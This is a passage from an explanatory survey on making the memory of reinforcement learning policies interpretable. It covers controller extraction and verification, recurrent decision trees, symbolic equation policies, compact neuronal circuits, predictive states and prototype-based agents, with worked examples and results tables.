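In each line, the first term covers a successful step and the second a failed one. The solution is x = 5/6 and y = 1/6. The agent enters the corridor in node L, so the controller's value is x, or about 0.833, and by symmetry it is the same after a right cue. This calculation has no sampling error, whereas an average over 512 simulated episodes would have a standard error of about 0.016. It also shows that the loss comes from the controller switching nodes by mistake, since x rises to 1 if that never happens.

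The same method works on much larger problems. One of Hudák and colleagues' drone problems has 520,000 states, so a three-node controller gives at most 1.56 million equations, which a program called a *model checker* can solve. A recurrent policy also moves between pairs of an environment state and a hidden state, but every new history can produce a new hidden state, so in general there are too many pairs to write equations for.

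The calculation requires the transition function T and the reward function R, which most reinforcement learning agents do not have. The result is exact only for the model, so if the real drone drifts more in the wind than the modelled one, the calculated value will be wrong.

### Extract, check, improve

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu calculate such guarantees for controllers that they extract from recurrent policies. A method that Carr and others published in 2019 had already used verification to guide the training of recurrent policies, but people had to design the memory structure of its controllers by hand. In the newer method, the memory structure comes from the network itself. The user states what the agent must do in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually"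 and "until". A requirement might be that the agent eventually reaches a target with probability at least 0.9. The method then runs in a loop:

1. Insert a quantized bottleneck with B units into the trained network and extract a controller with at most 3ᴮ memory nodes.
2. Combine the controller with the POMDP and calculate the probability that it meets the requirement.
3. If the probability is too low, collect the *critical* pairs of node and state, which are responsible for the failure. Measure how undecided the controller is in them.
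4. If it is undecided, train the network further on data chosen with the help of these pairs. If it is decided, add a unit to the bottleneck. Then extract again.

The measure of indecision is the entropy of the action probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.12. An even split at a critical moment suggests that the network never learned what to do there. A firm choice that fails suggests that the controller has too little memory to distinguish situations that need different actions. (One passage of the paper gives the rule in step 4 the other way round, but its introduction and its worked example both agree with the version here.)

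In that example, an agent starts in one of three states that look the same and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds from only one of the three, so its probability of success is 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the loop adds memory. The requirement is then met by a two-node controller that alternates between up and down.

Carr and colleagues report that their controllers came within 2% of the optimum, which is roughly true of the four smallest mazes and grids, but on the next two the controllers' cost was 9% and 10% above the best solver's. On larger problems, the two general POMDP solvers in the comparison ran out of memory. In a grid of 625 cells, their 16-node controller had an expected cost of 35, compared with 531 for a controller from the 2019 method. In one navigation task, verification took 2 of the procedure's 312 seconds.

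The loop can fail even when a suitable controller exists. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* points out that the general problem is undecidable, so every method for it is incomplete.

### Training by trial and error, then extracting

Carr and colleagues trained their networks using policies calculated for a fully observable version of the task. This limits the method to problems where such policies are easy to calculate and useful to imitate. Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, instead trains the recurrent policy by reinforcement learning. It uses the known model only to simulate the environment and check the result.

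The policy has a 32-unit LSTM and learns by *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the action probabilities in each update. Training takes about 23 minutes. Lexpop then records about a million steps of the policy's behaviour and extracts a controller in one of two ways.

The first, *Alergia*, merges histories after which the policy acts similarly. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree in which histories with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges pairs of branching points if a statistical test finds no significant difference in the policy's later actions. In the T-maze, "left cue, corridor" and "left cue, corridor, corridor" would merge, because the agent turns left at the junction after both. "Right cue, corridor" would stay separate. If the policy behaves like some finite-state controller, Alergia finds an equivalent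 one given enough data, but users can't easily control the controller's size.

The second is the imitating network with N memory nodes described in the previous section, which Hudák and colleagues call SIG. Its memory layer computes a score pᵢ for each node, adds random noise gᵢ and outputs

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

The temperature τ falls during training, so the network can learn from a blend of nodes early on and puts nearly all the weight on one by the end. For example, if the noisy scores for three nodes are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1, and 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0 at τ = 0.2. The network also has larger layers than the original policy, so that it can express as much of the behaviour as possible without using memory.

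Hudák and colleagues first tried to train SIG with PPO, without a recurrent policy to imitate. Learning was much slower because the discrete memory interfered with exploration.

The table compares these policies with SAYNT, a planner that uses the full model to search for a good controller. Higher values are better. All the SIG controllers have 3 nodes, while the Alergia controllers average between 4 and 20.

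| Problem | States | SAYNT | Recurrent policy | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Replacing the recurrent policy with a SIG controller worsens performance by 0.32 in maze-10, 0.34 in network-3-8-20 and 0.03 in drone-2-8-1, about 4% to 5% of the original value in each case. In the two largest problems, the controllers still perform far better than SAYNT, which has too many beliefs to explore there.

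In rocks-16, the extracted controller performs only 0.53 worse than the recurrent policy, but SAYNT outperforms the recurrent policy by more than 11. The recurrent policy's shortfall therefore comes from training, not from the limit on memory. Someone who compared only the network and its extracted controller would see a loss of about 1% and might think the result was good. SAYNT's solution is also a finite-state controller, so a controller of this form can outperform the network on this problem. However, SAYNT's controllers typically have a more complicated structure than the extracted ones.

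The small differences in the table are less certain than they look. The controllers' values are exact for the model, but the recurrent policies' values are estimated from simulations. Those simulations stopped after about 600 steps and counted unfinished episodes as failures, which may slightly understate the recurrent policies' performance. The controllers were also extracted from recordings of a version of the policy that could not choose unavailable actions, which Hudák and colleagues say slightly affected performance. Part of each gap may therefore be unrelated to memory.

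### One controller for many environments

Computing a controller's performance exactly takes more computation when the controller has to work in many versions of an environment without knowing which one it is in. Hudák and colleagues score such a controller by its result in the version where it does worst. If controller A earns 10 in one version and 2 in another, while B earns 6 and 5, B is better because its score is 5 and A's is 2.

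A finite-state controller can be checked without simulating every version of the problem, which would be slow. Lexpop trains a recurrent policy on a few versions, extracts a controller, and uses a verification tool to find the version where that controller does worst. It adds this version to the training set and repeats. In a drone problem with 3,200 versions, adding random versions instead made training unstable and left a very large gap between the recurrent policy and the controller.

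The avoidance task from the previous section, avoid-large, has 7,056 versions. The recurrent policy's score is an average over its training versions, while the controller's is its worst result on any version. This difference could explain the widening gap between their scores, so Hudák and colleagues also tested the controller on the training versions. Their experiment with continuous memory, also described there, then pointed to the limit on memory as the cause.

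But that experiment doesn't show how much memory would be enough. The controllers in avoid-large could have at most 10 nodes, and used 8.8 on average. A controller with 50 nodes might close most of the gap and still be easy to verify, or the task might require far more. Plotting return against the number of nodes would show how many are needed.

Even with this loss, the extracted controllers beat the specialised planner they were compared with on the larger families of environments. In avoid-large, their average worst-case value was −171, against −228 for the planner. The planner did better on two of the smallest families.

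### Checking the recurrent network itself

When no small controller performs well enough, one can try to verify the original network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this an open challenge. Earlier methods either convert the network to a finite-state machine or assume known environment dynamics. They may also include hidden states the agent could never reach, and so report failures that could never happen.

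Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, run the policy to find out which hidden states it can reach, then estimate how likely undesired behaviour is, with a statistical bound on the error. In general, if 3,000 independent samples contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is weaker than an exact calculation, but it applies to the network that will run, and the network loses no return. The hidden state remains as hard to read as before.

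### Whether a small controller is readable

An extracted controller can have a small memory and still have a very large set of rules. The three-node controller for evade-n17 is the table of about 474,000 entries mentioned in the previous section. Each entry gives the probabilities of the actions and of the next node. Reading the table at one entry per second would take five and a half days nonstop.

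People who work on such controllers often treat small size as a sign of readability. In *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies*, Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) learn automata much smaller than the original tables and conclude that their size makes them more explainable. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) object that a drawing of an automaton leaves out most of the policy, because each node stands for a whole table of actions and each arrow may stand for thousands of observations.

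They solve this by giving every node two decision trees, one to choose the action and one to choose the next node. The trees test named parts of the observation, such as whether there is a wall to the north. The algorithm keeps splitting the controller's table until every leaf contains a single answer, so the trees reproduce the controller exactly and the return does not change. The table shows the size of some controllers before and after this conversion.

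| Controller | Memory nodes | Action table (rows) | Action trees (tree nodes) | Switching table (rows) | Switching trees (tree nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evade, N = 7 | 30 | 1,085 | 758 | 477,329 | 9,226 |
| rocks-16 | 2 | 2,621 | 826 | 2,774 | 4 |
| refuel, N = 6 | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| rocks, N = 4 | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |

The improvement is largest for the switching rules. In this evade controller, the table is so long because these rules depend on both the current and the next observation. In rocks-16, the two switching trees have only four nodes in total, so a single yes-or-no test must decide when the memory changes, which is about as readable as memory can be. But the same controller's action trees have 826 nodes, and the evade controller's switching trees have more than 9,000, too many for anyone to take in as a whole. In the smaller rocks problem, the action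 trees are larger than the table they replace.

Azeem and colleagues used controllers from planning tools, though they list controllers extracted from recurrent networks as possible inputs. SIG controllers would probably be harder to convert to trees, because a SIG controller can have slightly different action probabilities in every entry. An exact tree would then need almost as many leaves as the table has rows. Keeping only the most likely action in each entry could make the trees much smaller, but it would change the policy and require recalculating its value.

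Azeem and colleagues also looked at what a person can learn from the trees. In refuel, a rover crosses a slippery 6 × 6 grid with limited fuel. In the first node's trees, the rover goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets a wall, and refuels whenever it can. Once it has refuelled at a second station, it changes node and heads south and then east to the goal. They found that such rules were easy to put into English but still did not amount to an intuitive explanation, because a person had to notice that the first set of moves means "going in circles". The team could not get this insight from the original tables.

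A four-node controller for treating heart disease was less successful. It begins with an electrocardiogram and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test, which makes sense. But its later nodes choose between treatments at random with various probabilities, and Azeem and colleagues say these are hard to interpret and need human judgement. They judged all these cases themselves and did not test whether other people could predict what the controllers would do.

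### Verified is not the same as understood

An engineer can verify that the evade-n17 controller succeeds 84% of the time in the model without understanding any of its 474,000 entries. By contrast, a person can read the faulty T-maze controller's rules in a minute but would need the equations to find that its value is 0.833.

Verification can help people understand a controller by narrowing down what they need to inspect. The critical pairs in Carr and colleagues' method identify the memory nodes and situations behind a failure, so a person can start with a few entries instead of the whole table. But this works only if the requirement expresses what the person wants, and such requirements are easy to misread. *STL* (2023) reports experiments suggesting that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that experts overestimate the interpretability of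 these specifications.

Carr and colleagues' navigation tasks, for example, require the robot to avoid obstacles until it reaches the target area. A robot that drives into an obstacle just after reaching the target still meets this requirement, although a reader could easily take the requirement to mean that the robot never hits one.

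## Policies built with readable memory from the start

The methods in the last two sections search for a smaller machine that behaves like a trained recurrent policy. A designer can also give the memory a readable form before training begins. This avoids the problem of fidelity, but the policy has to learn good behaviour within the restricted form.

### Recurrent trees in StarCraft

*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds decision trees that have their own memory, unlike the trees in earlier sections, which either had no memory or were built to express the rules of an existing controller. The paper applies them to cooperative battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent sees only its surroundings and the team learns from a shared reward.

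The trees are *soft*, which means that every node sends its input down both branches, with probabilities that add up to 1. Given the observation o and the old memory h, node j goes left with probability

pⱼ = σ(wⱼ · o + vⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The probability Pₗ of reaching leaf l is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf stores one learned number θₗ. The tree's new memory, and its value for each action a, are

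h′ = Σₗ Pₗ θₗ  and  Q(a) = h′ × w(a)

Suppose a tree has one decision node, with a left leaf that stores 1 and a right leaf that stores −0.5. If the node goes left with probability 0.8, the memory becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. Multiplying this by weights of 2 for attacking and −1 for retreating gives the actions values of 1.4 and −0.7, so the agent attacks.

A single tree of this kind is very limited because every action's value is a multiple of the same number, so only that number's sign affects which action has the highest value. Liu and colleagues therefore give each agent 32 trees, each with 7 nodes and 8 leaves, and add up their action values. The trees' 32 numbers form the hidden state for the next time step. A second set of trees assigns each agent a positive weight, and the team's value is the weighted sum of the agents' values.

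The fairest test of the readable memory is to keep the second set of trees and change only the agents. The table shows win rates averaged over eight training runs.

| Battle | Agents with a recurrent network | Agents with recurrent trees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 69.2% | 71.9% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 87.9% | 84.0% |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 78.9% | 84.8% |

The trees did better in two of the three comparisons, but the standard deviations range from 5 to 15 percentage points, so the results don't clearly show that interpretability hurts or helps performance. The recurrent trees also did much better than two kinds of memoryless tree, though memory may not explain the whole difference, because the memoryless policies did not combine 32 trees.

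How much a person can read from these agents is less clear. Liu and colleagues interpret individual nodes by their largest weights. In a battle of three Marines against three, one node puts large weights on whether a particular enemy is visible and on the agent's own health. High values lead towards a leaf that favours attacking that enemy, and low values lead towards moving west. But the agent's choice depends on all the leaves of all 32 trees, so someone who follows one path through one tree sees only a small part of the calculation. The trees have 224 nodes in total, and each weighs every feature of the observation.

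Their measure of feature importance also leaves out the weights on the memory, h. It sums the nodes' weights on the observation, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that node, so it can't show that an agent retreated because of something it saw ten steps earlier. It does identify observation features that affect the policy's performance. In the three-against-three battle, setting the most important tenth of the features to zero at each step cut the win rate from 100% to 64%, while zeroing the least important tenth cut it only to 97%.

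In a user study, 20 people rated how well each agent's weight in the team matched what happened on screen. They gave MIXRTs 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 and 3.0 for two standard methods. Liu and colleagues did not ask about the trees themselves because they thought the large number of features would frustrate non-experts.

### A recurrent tree for clinical decisions

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses a recurrent tree to describe how doctors make decisions. The tree learns from records of what doctors did, with no reward, so this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. Its scores measure how well it predicts the doctors' choices, not whether those choices helped the patients.

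The same tree handles every visit. Its nodes combine the latest observations z with a vector h that summarises the patient's history. Each leaf stores a probability for each action, a new history vector, and a prediction of the observations at the next visit. During training, the algorithm grows the tree by splitting leaves in two and keeping each split that improves performance on held-out data. Finally, it removes branches that few cases reach.

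The predicted action comes from the most probable leaf. If the new history vector also comes from that leaf, the memory can take only as many values as the tree has leaves. The policy is then a finite-state controller whose memory node is the last leaf the patient reached.

The table shows how well three models predicted the doctors' decisions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the model ranks every visit where the doctor took the action above every visit where the doctor did not.

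| Decision | Memoryless tree | Recurrent network | POETREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering an MRI scan for possible dementia | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Prescribing antibiotics in intensive care | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Treating simulated patients | – | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Five practising clinicians scored how well they could understand each model's decisions. The memoryless tree received 9.3 out of 10, POETREE's recurrent tree 8.3, and the recurrent network 0.3. On these data, the recurrent tree predicts about as well as the network and scores only one point lower for readability than the memoryless tree.

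The results are less impressive in absolute terms. A score of 0.62 means the tree predicts the doctors' scan decisions poorly, so it is a readable account of only part of what they do. The near-perfect score is for simulated doctors who treat a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. That rule needs only three memory states: the latest positive test was one visit ago, two visits ago, or neither.

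### Whether a tree with a hidden vector is readable

A tree can be readable in form and still depend on a history vector that nobody can explain. Suppose one of POETREE's nodes goes right when 2z + h − 3 is above 0, where z is the severity of the patient's symptoms and h is one entry of the history vector. Since h is known before the visit, it only shifts the threshold for z. The node tests whether severity is above 1.1 for a patient with h = 0.8, and above 1.9 for a patient with h = −0.8.

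A doctor can read the tree for today's visit without knowing anything about h. To understand why the threshold is lower for the first patient, the doctor needs to know what h = 0.8 stands for. If the history vector always comes from the last leaf and the tree is small, a person can list the possible vectors and label each with the conditions that lead to its leaf, such as "severe symptoms at the last visit, after an abnormal scan".

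This doesn't work for MIXRTs, because their memory is a blend of all the leaves and can take infinitely many values. The 32 numbers in that memory are about as hard to label as the hidden state of a small GRU. How readable the memory is depends less on the tree structure than on how many different values the memory can take.

### Differential equations with two memory variables

de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming*, write the memory as a few variables that change according to short equations. If y is the observation, u the action, x* the target and a₁, a₂, … the memory variables, the policy has the form

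daᵢ/dt = fᵢ(a, y, u, x*)  and  u = g(a, x*)

They usually allow two memory variables. The formulas f and g come from *genetic programming*, a search method modelled on evolution:

1. Generate 500 to 1,000 random policies, each consisting of one formula per memory variable and one per action.
2. Run every policy in the environment and score it by its return, minus a penalty for long formulas.
3. Let the policies with the highest scores produce offspring, either by swapping parts of formulas between two policies or by changing one policy at random.
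4. Repeat for 30 to 100 generations and keep the best policy.

The search therefore learns from reward, but it doesn't need gradients.

In one task, the policy has to hold a mass on a spring at a target position. The mass is at position x and its acceleration is −x + u, apart from random disturbances. The policy receives a noisy reading y of the position and no information about the velocity. The best policy that the search found is

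- u = 0.45(a₁ + x*)
- da₁/dt = 2a₂ − u + x*
- da₂/dt = −a₂ − 0.99u + y

A person can calculate the mass's resting position from the equations, without running a simulation. At rest, nothing changes, so the acceleration is zero and u must equal x. Without the noise, the last equation then gives a₂ = x − 0.99x = 0.01x. The second equation becomes 0.02x − x + x* = 0, so x = 1.02x*. The mass settles 2% beyond its target, an error that adjusting the coefficients could correct.

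The equations also show how the memory makes up for the missing velocity. A mass on a frictionless spring keeps swinging unless a force opposes its velocity. In a regular swing, the position a quarter of a cycle ago is proportional to the current velocity, with the opposite sign, so a force proportional to that earlier position slows the mass. At the spring's natural frequency, the two memory variables delay the position signal by 77 degrees, close to the 90 degrees of a quarter cycle. The equations are short, but seeing this in them takes some control theory, because neither a₁ nor a₂ has a label such as "velocity".

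de Vries and colleagues interpret a policy for a chemical reactor in a similar way. One of its memory variables settles at 2.92 and scales the response, while the other tracks the gap between the measured temperature and its target. Once the first has settled, it stores nothing about the past, so the working memory is a single number. In another policy, a reader can see immediately that two memory variables are useless, because none of the other formulas contains them. A GRU gives no such indication. Even so, de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between memory and action is not always easy to understand.

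The table gives the return of the best policy from 20 runs of each method on four of the seven experiments. The returns are negative because they measure costs, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Equations without memory | Equations with memory | Neural network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, position only | −903 | −63 | −73 |
| Spring, varying stiffness and friction | −110 | −46 | −48 |
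| Two-link arm, no velocities | −250 | −110 | −101 |
| Chemical reactor | −1,059 | −845 | −1,018 |

Memory clearly helps when the policy can't observe the velocity. The best memoryless formula for the spring is u = 0.75x* − 0.11, which ignores the observation. The readable policies beat the neural network in three of the seven experiments and came fairly close in the others. They use 12 to 27 symbols and numbers, compared with roughly 200 for the network.

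The neural network in this comparison has five memory variables, whose rates of change depend on a single layer of weights, and is trained with an evolutionary method. It is not an LSTM or a GRU. It was still improving when training on the reactor stopped, so its worse result there may be due more to the length of training than to the value of equations.

The best of 20 runs also performs better than a user can expect from a single run. On the spring with varying properties and on the reactor, some searches produced policies with memory that did worse than all the memoryless ones. The neural policies were more consistent on the spring. De Vries and colleagues attribute the failures to the huge number of possible formulas, which grows with the number of observations and actions in a task.

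### Small circuits with liquid time constants

Another approach limits the number of neurons and the connections between them. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues took the wiring of a circuit from the worm *C. elegans* and trained it to control robots. This circuit makes the worm move forwards or backwards after a tap on its dish. Signals pass from sensory neurons through interneurons to the neurons that control movement, and the interneurons also connect back to one another.

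The memory is the electrical potential V of each neuron. Leaving out the direct electrical links between neurons, it follows

C dV/dt = ω₀(E₀ − V) + Σⱼ ωⱼ gⱼ (Eⱼ − V)

The first term pulls V towards a resting value E₀. Each synapse j pulls V towards its own value Eⱼ, which is high for an excitatory synapse and low for an inhibitory one. The factor gⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the synapse is open. Collecting the terms that contain V gives a time constant of C / (ω₀ + Σⱼ ωⱼ gⱼ), so the neuron reacts faster when more of its synapses are open.

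The same researchers later turned this property into a general design, the *liquid time-constant network*. Each entry x of its hidden state follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

where f is a learned function of the input and the hidden state, and τ and A are learned constants. For example, if τ = 1 second and A = 1, an entry with f = 0 fades towards 0 with a time constant of 1 second. When f rises to 3, the entry moves towards 0.75 with a time constant of 0.25 seconds. The function f therefore does a similar job to a GRU's update gate.

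The worm circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses, out of 121 possible connections. Hasani and colleagues keep the wiring fixed and adjust only the properties of the neurons and synapses. Their algorithm changes these properties at random and keeps the changes that improve the return, so the results come from reinforcement learning. On an inverted pendulum, the circuit scored 1,168 and a memoryless network trained with PPO scored 1,187. On MountainCar, the circuit scored 91.5 and the memoryless network 94.6. The circuit's pendulum score probably excludes failed runs, because its average is 866 in another comparison that includes them.

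The worm's wiring seems to contribute to performance. It averaged 91.5 on MountainCar and 2,891 on HalfCheetah, while random circuits with the same number of neurons and synapses averaged 54 and 1,743. Hasani and colleagues also report that the worm circuit matched an LSTM with the same number of cells on the simple tasks and beat it on HalfCheetah. But an LSTM with about a dozen cells is a weak baseline, so this doesn't show that the circuit can match a recurrent policy of normal size.

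They claim that people can interpret the trained circuit one neuron at a time. This is most plausible in their parking task, where one command neuron drives the robot forwards and to the right, and another drives it forwards and to the left. A person can read these roles directly from the wiring. In HalfCheetah, however, a learned layer compresses 17 observations into two numbers, and only these reach the sensory neurons. The circuit is still small, but its inputs no longer correspond to individual observations.

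### Fitting decision trees to single neurons

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tested such claims on a later version of these circuits, called *neural circuit policies*. Two members of the team had also worked on the worm circuit. They compared the circuits with LSTMs, GRUs and other small networks with a similar number of cells. For each neuron:

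1. Run the policy and record the neuron's activity together with named facts about the environment, such as the angle and speed of a joint.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the activity from those facts.
3. Read each path through the tree as a rule, for example "the angle is positive and the speed is below 2".
4. Train a classifier that works backwards from the neuron's activity to the rule.

A neuron is easy to interpret if a few short rules describe it. Wang and colleagues also measure whether each rule is specific to one neuron. For each rule, they find the two neurons whose activity carries the most information about it and subtract the lower amount from the higher. They divide the difference by the uncertainty about the rule to get the *mutual information gap*, which they correct for overlap between rules.

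This measure detects mixing that an agent's size does not reveal. Suppose that all four combinations are equally likely for the agent from an earlier section, which has to remember whether it holds a key and whether a door is open. If each fact has its own neuron, the gap for "holds the key" is 1. If one neuron stores half the sum of the two facts and the other stores half their difference, each neuron carries half a bit about the key, so the gap is 0.

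| Task and training | Network | Mutual information gap | Rules per neuron | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, reinforcement learning | LSTM | 0.15 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| | GRU | 0.18 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| | Neural circuit | 0.22 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Driving from camera images, imitation | LSTM | 0.20 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| | GRU | 0.16 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| | Neural circuit | 0.39 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

The circuit has the largest gap in both tasks. Its rules are also the fewest and shortest in HalfCheetah, though the GRU's are slightly fewer and shorter in the driving task. In HalfCheetah, some of the circuit's neurons have recognisable roles. One follows the phases of the running movement, and another becomes most active when the robot is about to trip or flip over, so an engineer could use it as a warning signal.

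The comparison may favour the circuits. Wang and colleagues examined only the circuit's layer of command neurons, but the whole recurrent state of the LSTM and GRU. If the circuit's other neurons also store information about the past, the comparison leaves out their rules. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the networks' returns, so the study can't show whether the more interpretable neurons reduce performance. They did not ask people to use the rules, and relied on an earlier user study to argue that shorter rules are easier to understand.

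The method is also badly suited to memory, because each tree predicts a neuron's activity from the state of the environment at the same moment. For example, a robot might have a neuron that records whether it has already searched the left room. If searching doesn't change the room, the current state doesn't show that the search happened, so the tree would fit badly even though the neuron has a simple meaning. Wang and colleagues list the restriction to a single time step as a limitation and suggest trees or logical formulas that cover several steps.

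### Memory that predicts observations

A hidden state can also have a defined meaning without consisting of rules or named variables. Hefny, Marinho and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks*, use a *predictive state*, which represents the probabilities of the next k observations for any choice of the next k actions. The agent updates it in two steps:

1. *Extend* the prediction from k to k + 1 observations, using a learned matrix.
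2. *Condition* it on the action the agent took and the observation it received, which leaves a prediction of the k observations after that.

The tiger problem from the first section shows how this works with k = 1. At the start, the agent expects the next report to be "left" or "right" with probability 0.5 each. Extending this prediction to two reports gives 0.3725 for left twice, 0.3725 for right twice, and 0.1275 for each mixed pair. Suppose the first report is "left". Dropping the pairs that begin with "right" leaves 0.3725 and 0.1275. Dividing 0.3725 by their sum gives a probability of 0.745 that the next report will also be "left".

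The prediction 0.745 carries the same information as the belief that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Unlike the belief, it refers only to something the agent can observe, so a person can check it by counting how often it comes true, without first naming the environment's hidden states.

The definition also helps with training. An ordinary recurrent network starts with random weights, but the matrix that extends the predictions can come from linear regression on recorded observations and actions. Hefny and colleagues then train the whole policy by reinforcement learning, with a loss that combines the return J and the prediction error:

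loss = −α₁ J + α₂ Σ (predicted observation − actual observation)²

Training on prediction error as well as reward pushes the hidden state to keep its meaning, which ordinary training on reward does not do. On a hopping robot, performance dropped when the prediction error was left out or when training started from random weights.

The predictive-state policy was tested on four simulated robots that reported their joint angles but not their velocities. It learned significantly better than a GRU on the hopping and walking robots. On a swimming robot, it was significantly better only than a policy that sees the last few observations. On CartPole, the GRU did better, but not significantly. Hiding velocities is a weak test of memory, and a policy that saw only the last two observations was very competitive on the hopping robot. The predictive state had a clear advantage over the window of recent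 observations when the observations were slightly noisy, but this advantage disappeared under heavy noise.

The learned state is also less readable than the example suggests. Hefny and colleagues compress 1,000 random features of the observations and actions into 10 to 30 dimensions, so no single entry is a labeled probability. A person can find out what the agent expects to observe after a given action, but a separate neural network still chooses the action. The policy also learned faster and more stably when it received recent observations as well as the predictive state. A perfect predictive state would make those observations unnecessary, so the learned state must have been missing useful information.

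Predictions over a short horizon can omit what the agent needs to remember. In the middle of a long T-maze, the next few observations are identical corridor cells whether the cue was left or right. With k = 5, the predictive state is therefore the same in both cases and doesn't encode the cue. To encode it, the predictions would have to extend past the junction to the reward, so a longer corridor would require a longer horizon.

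## Agents that decide by comparison with prototypes

An agent can choose an action by comparing its current situation with several stored examples, called *prototypes*. A person can then understand the choice by looking at the examples, without labelling the agent's internal vectors, much as a driver might explain that she braked because the road looked like a bend where she once skidded. The method comes from image classification, where the network ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images.

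### How PW-Net chooses an action

Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced the *Prototype-Wrapper Network* (PW-Net), which turns a trained agent into one that decides by comparison. The trained agent has an encoder f_enc, which turns the state s into a vector z, and a final layer that turns z into actions:

π(s) = W f_enc(s) + b

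PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out how it works:

1. Before training, people choose one or more example situations for each action. Each example has a fixed vector pᵢⱼ, where i is the action and j is the number of the example.
2. The encoder turns the current state into z.
3. A separate linear layer for each example projects z into the space where the comparison takes place: zᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ(z).
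4. PW-Net scores the similarity between zᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ. If d is the distance between them, then sim = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
5. The output for action i is the weighted sum a′ᵢ = Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ sim(zᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ).

People also set the weights W′ in advance, so training adjusts only the projection layers to reproduce the original agent's actions. Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes a racing game where the examples show turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking.

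The similarity score falls quickly with distance. With ε = 0.0001, it is 9.2 for a perfect match, 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01, 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, and 0.1 at a squared distance of 9. A few close examples therefore usually make up most of the sum.

Suppose a car has to choose between braking and accelerating, and each action has two examples with a weight of 1. The similarities below are invented.

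| Example | Action | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend ahead | brake | 2.0 |
| End of a straight | brake | 0.3 |
| Open road | accelerate | 0.4 |
| Leaving a bend | accelerate | 0.9 |

Braking gets 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 and accelerating gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the car brakes. Without the sharp-bend example, braking would get only 0.3 and the car would accelerate. A person can do this calculation in their head, but not the original network's.

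### What the wrapper costs

Kenny and colleagues reported that PW-Net performs no worse than the original agents. The table gives average returns for their four tasks, as listed in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026).

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | −1.16 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 4.05 |
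| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | −1.63 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 1.35 |

The claim holds well for Car Racing and Lunar Lander. In Bipedal Walker, the loss is about the size of the variation that Vamshi and Yang report for PW-Net. In Pong, PW-Net scores 11% lower than the original agent, a gap more than three times the reported variation. The PW-Net figures for Car Racing and Pong come from Kenny and colleagues' experiments, while Vamshi and Yang measured the original agents again. But Borzillo and colleagues found nearly the same gap in Pong, with the original agent scoring 11.94, so the loss is probably real. It is small compared with the losses from extracting finite-state machines in Breakout or Space Invaders.

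Kenny and colleagues also ran a user study, in which PW-Net supported better task performance and *trust calibration* than standard explanation methods or an unexplained agent. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent where it is competent and distrust it where it is likely to fail. Vamshi and Yang describe the study as evidence that people who see the examples can predict both the agent's successes and its failures.

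### Explaining an agent from its recorded play

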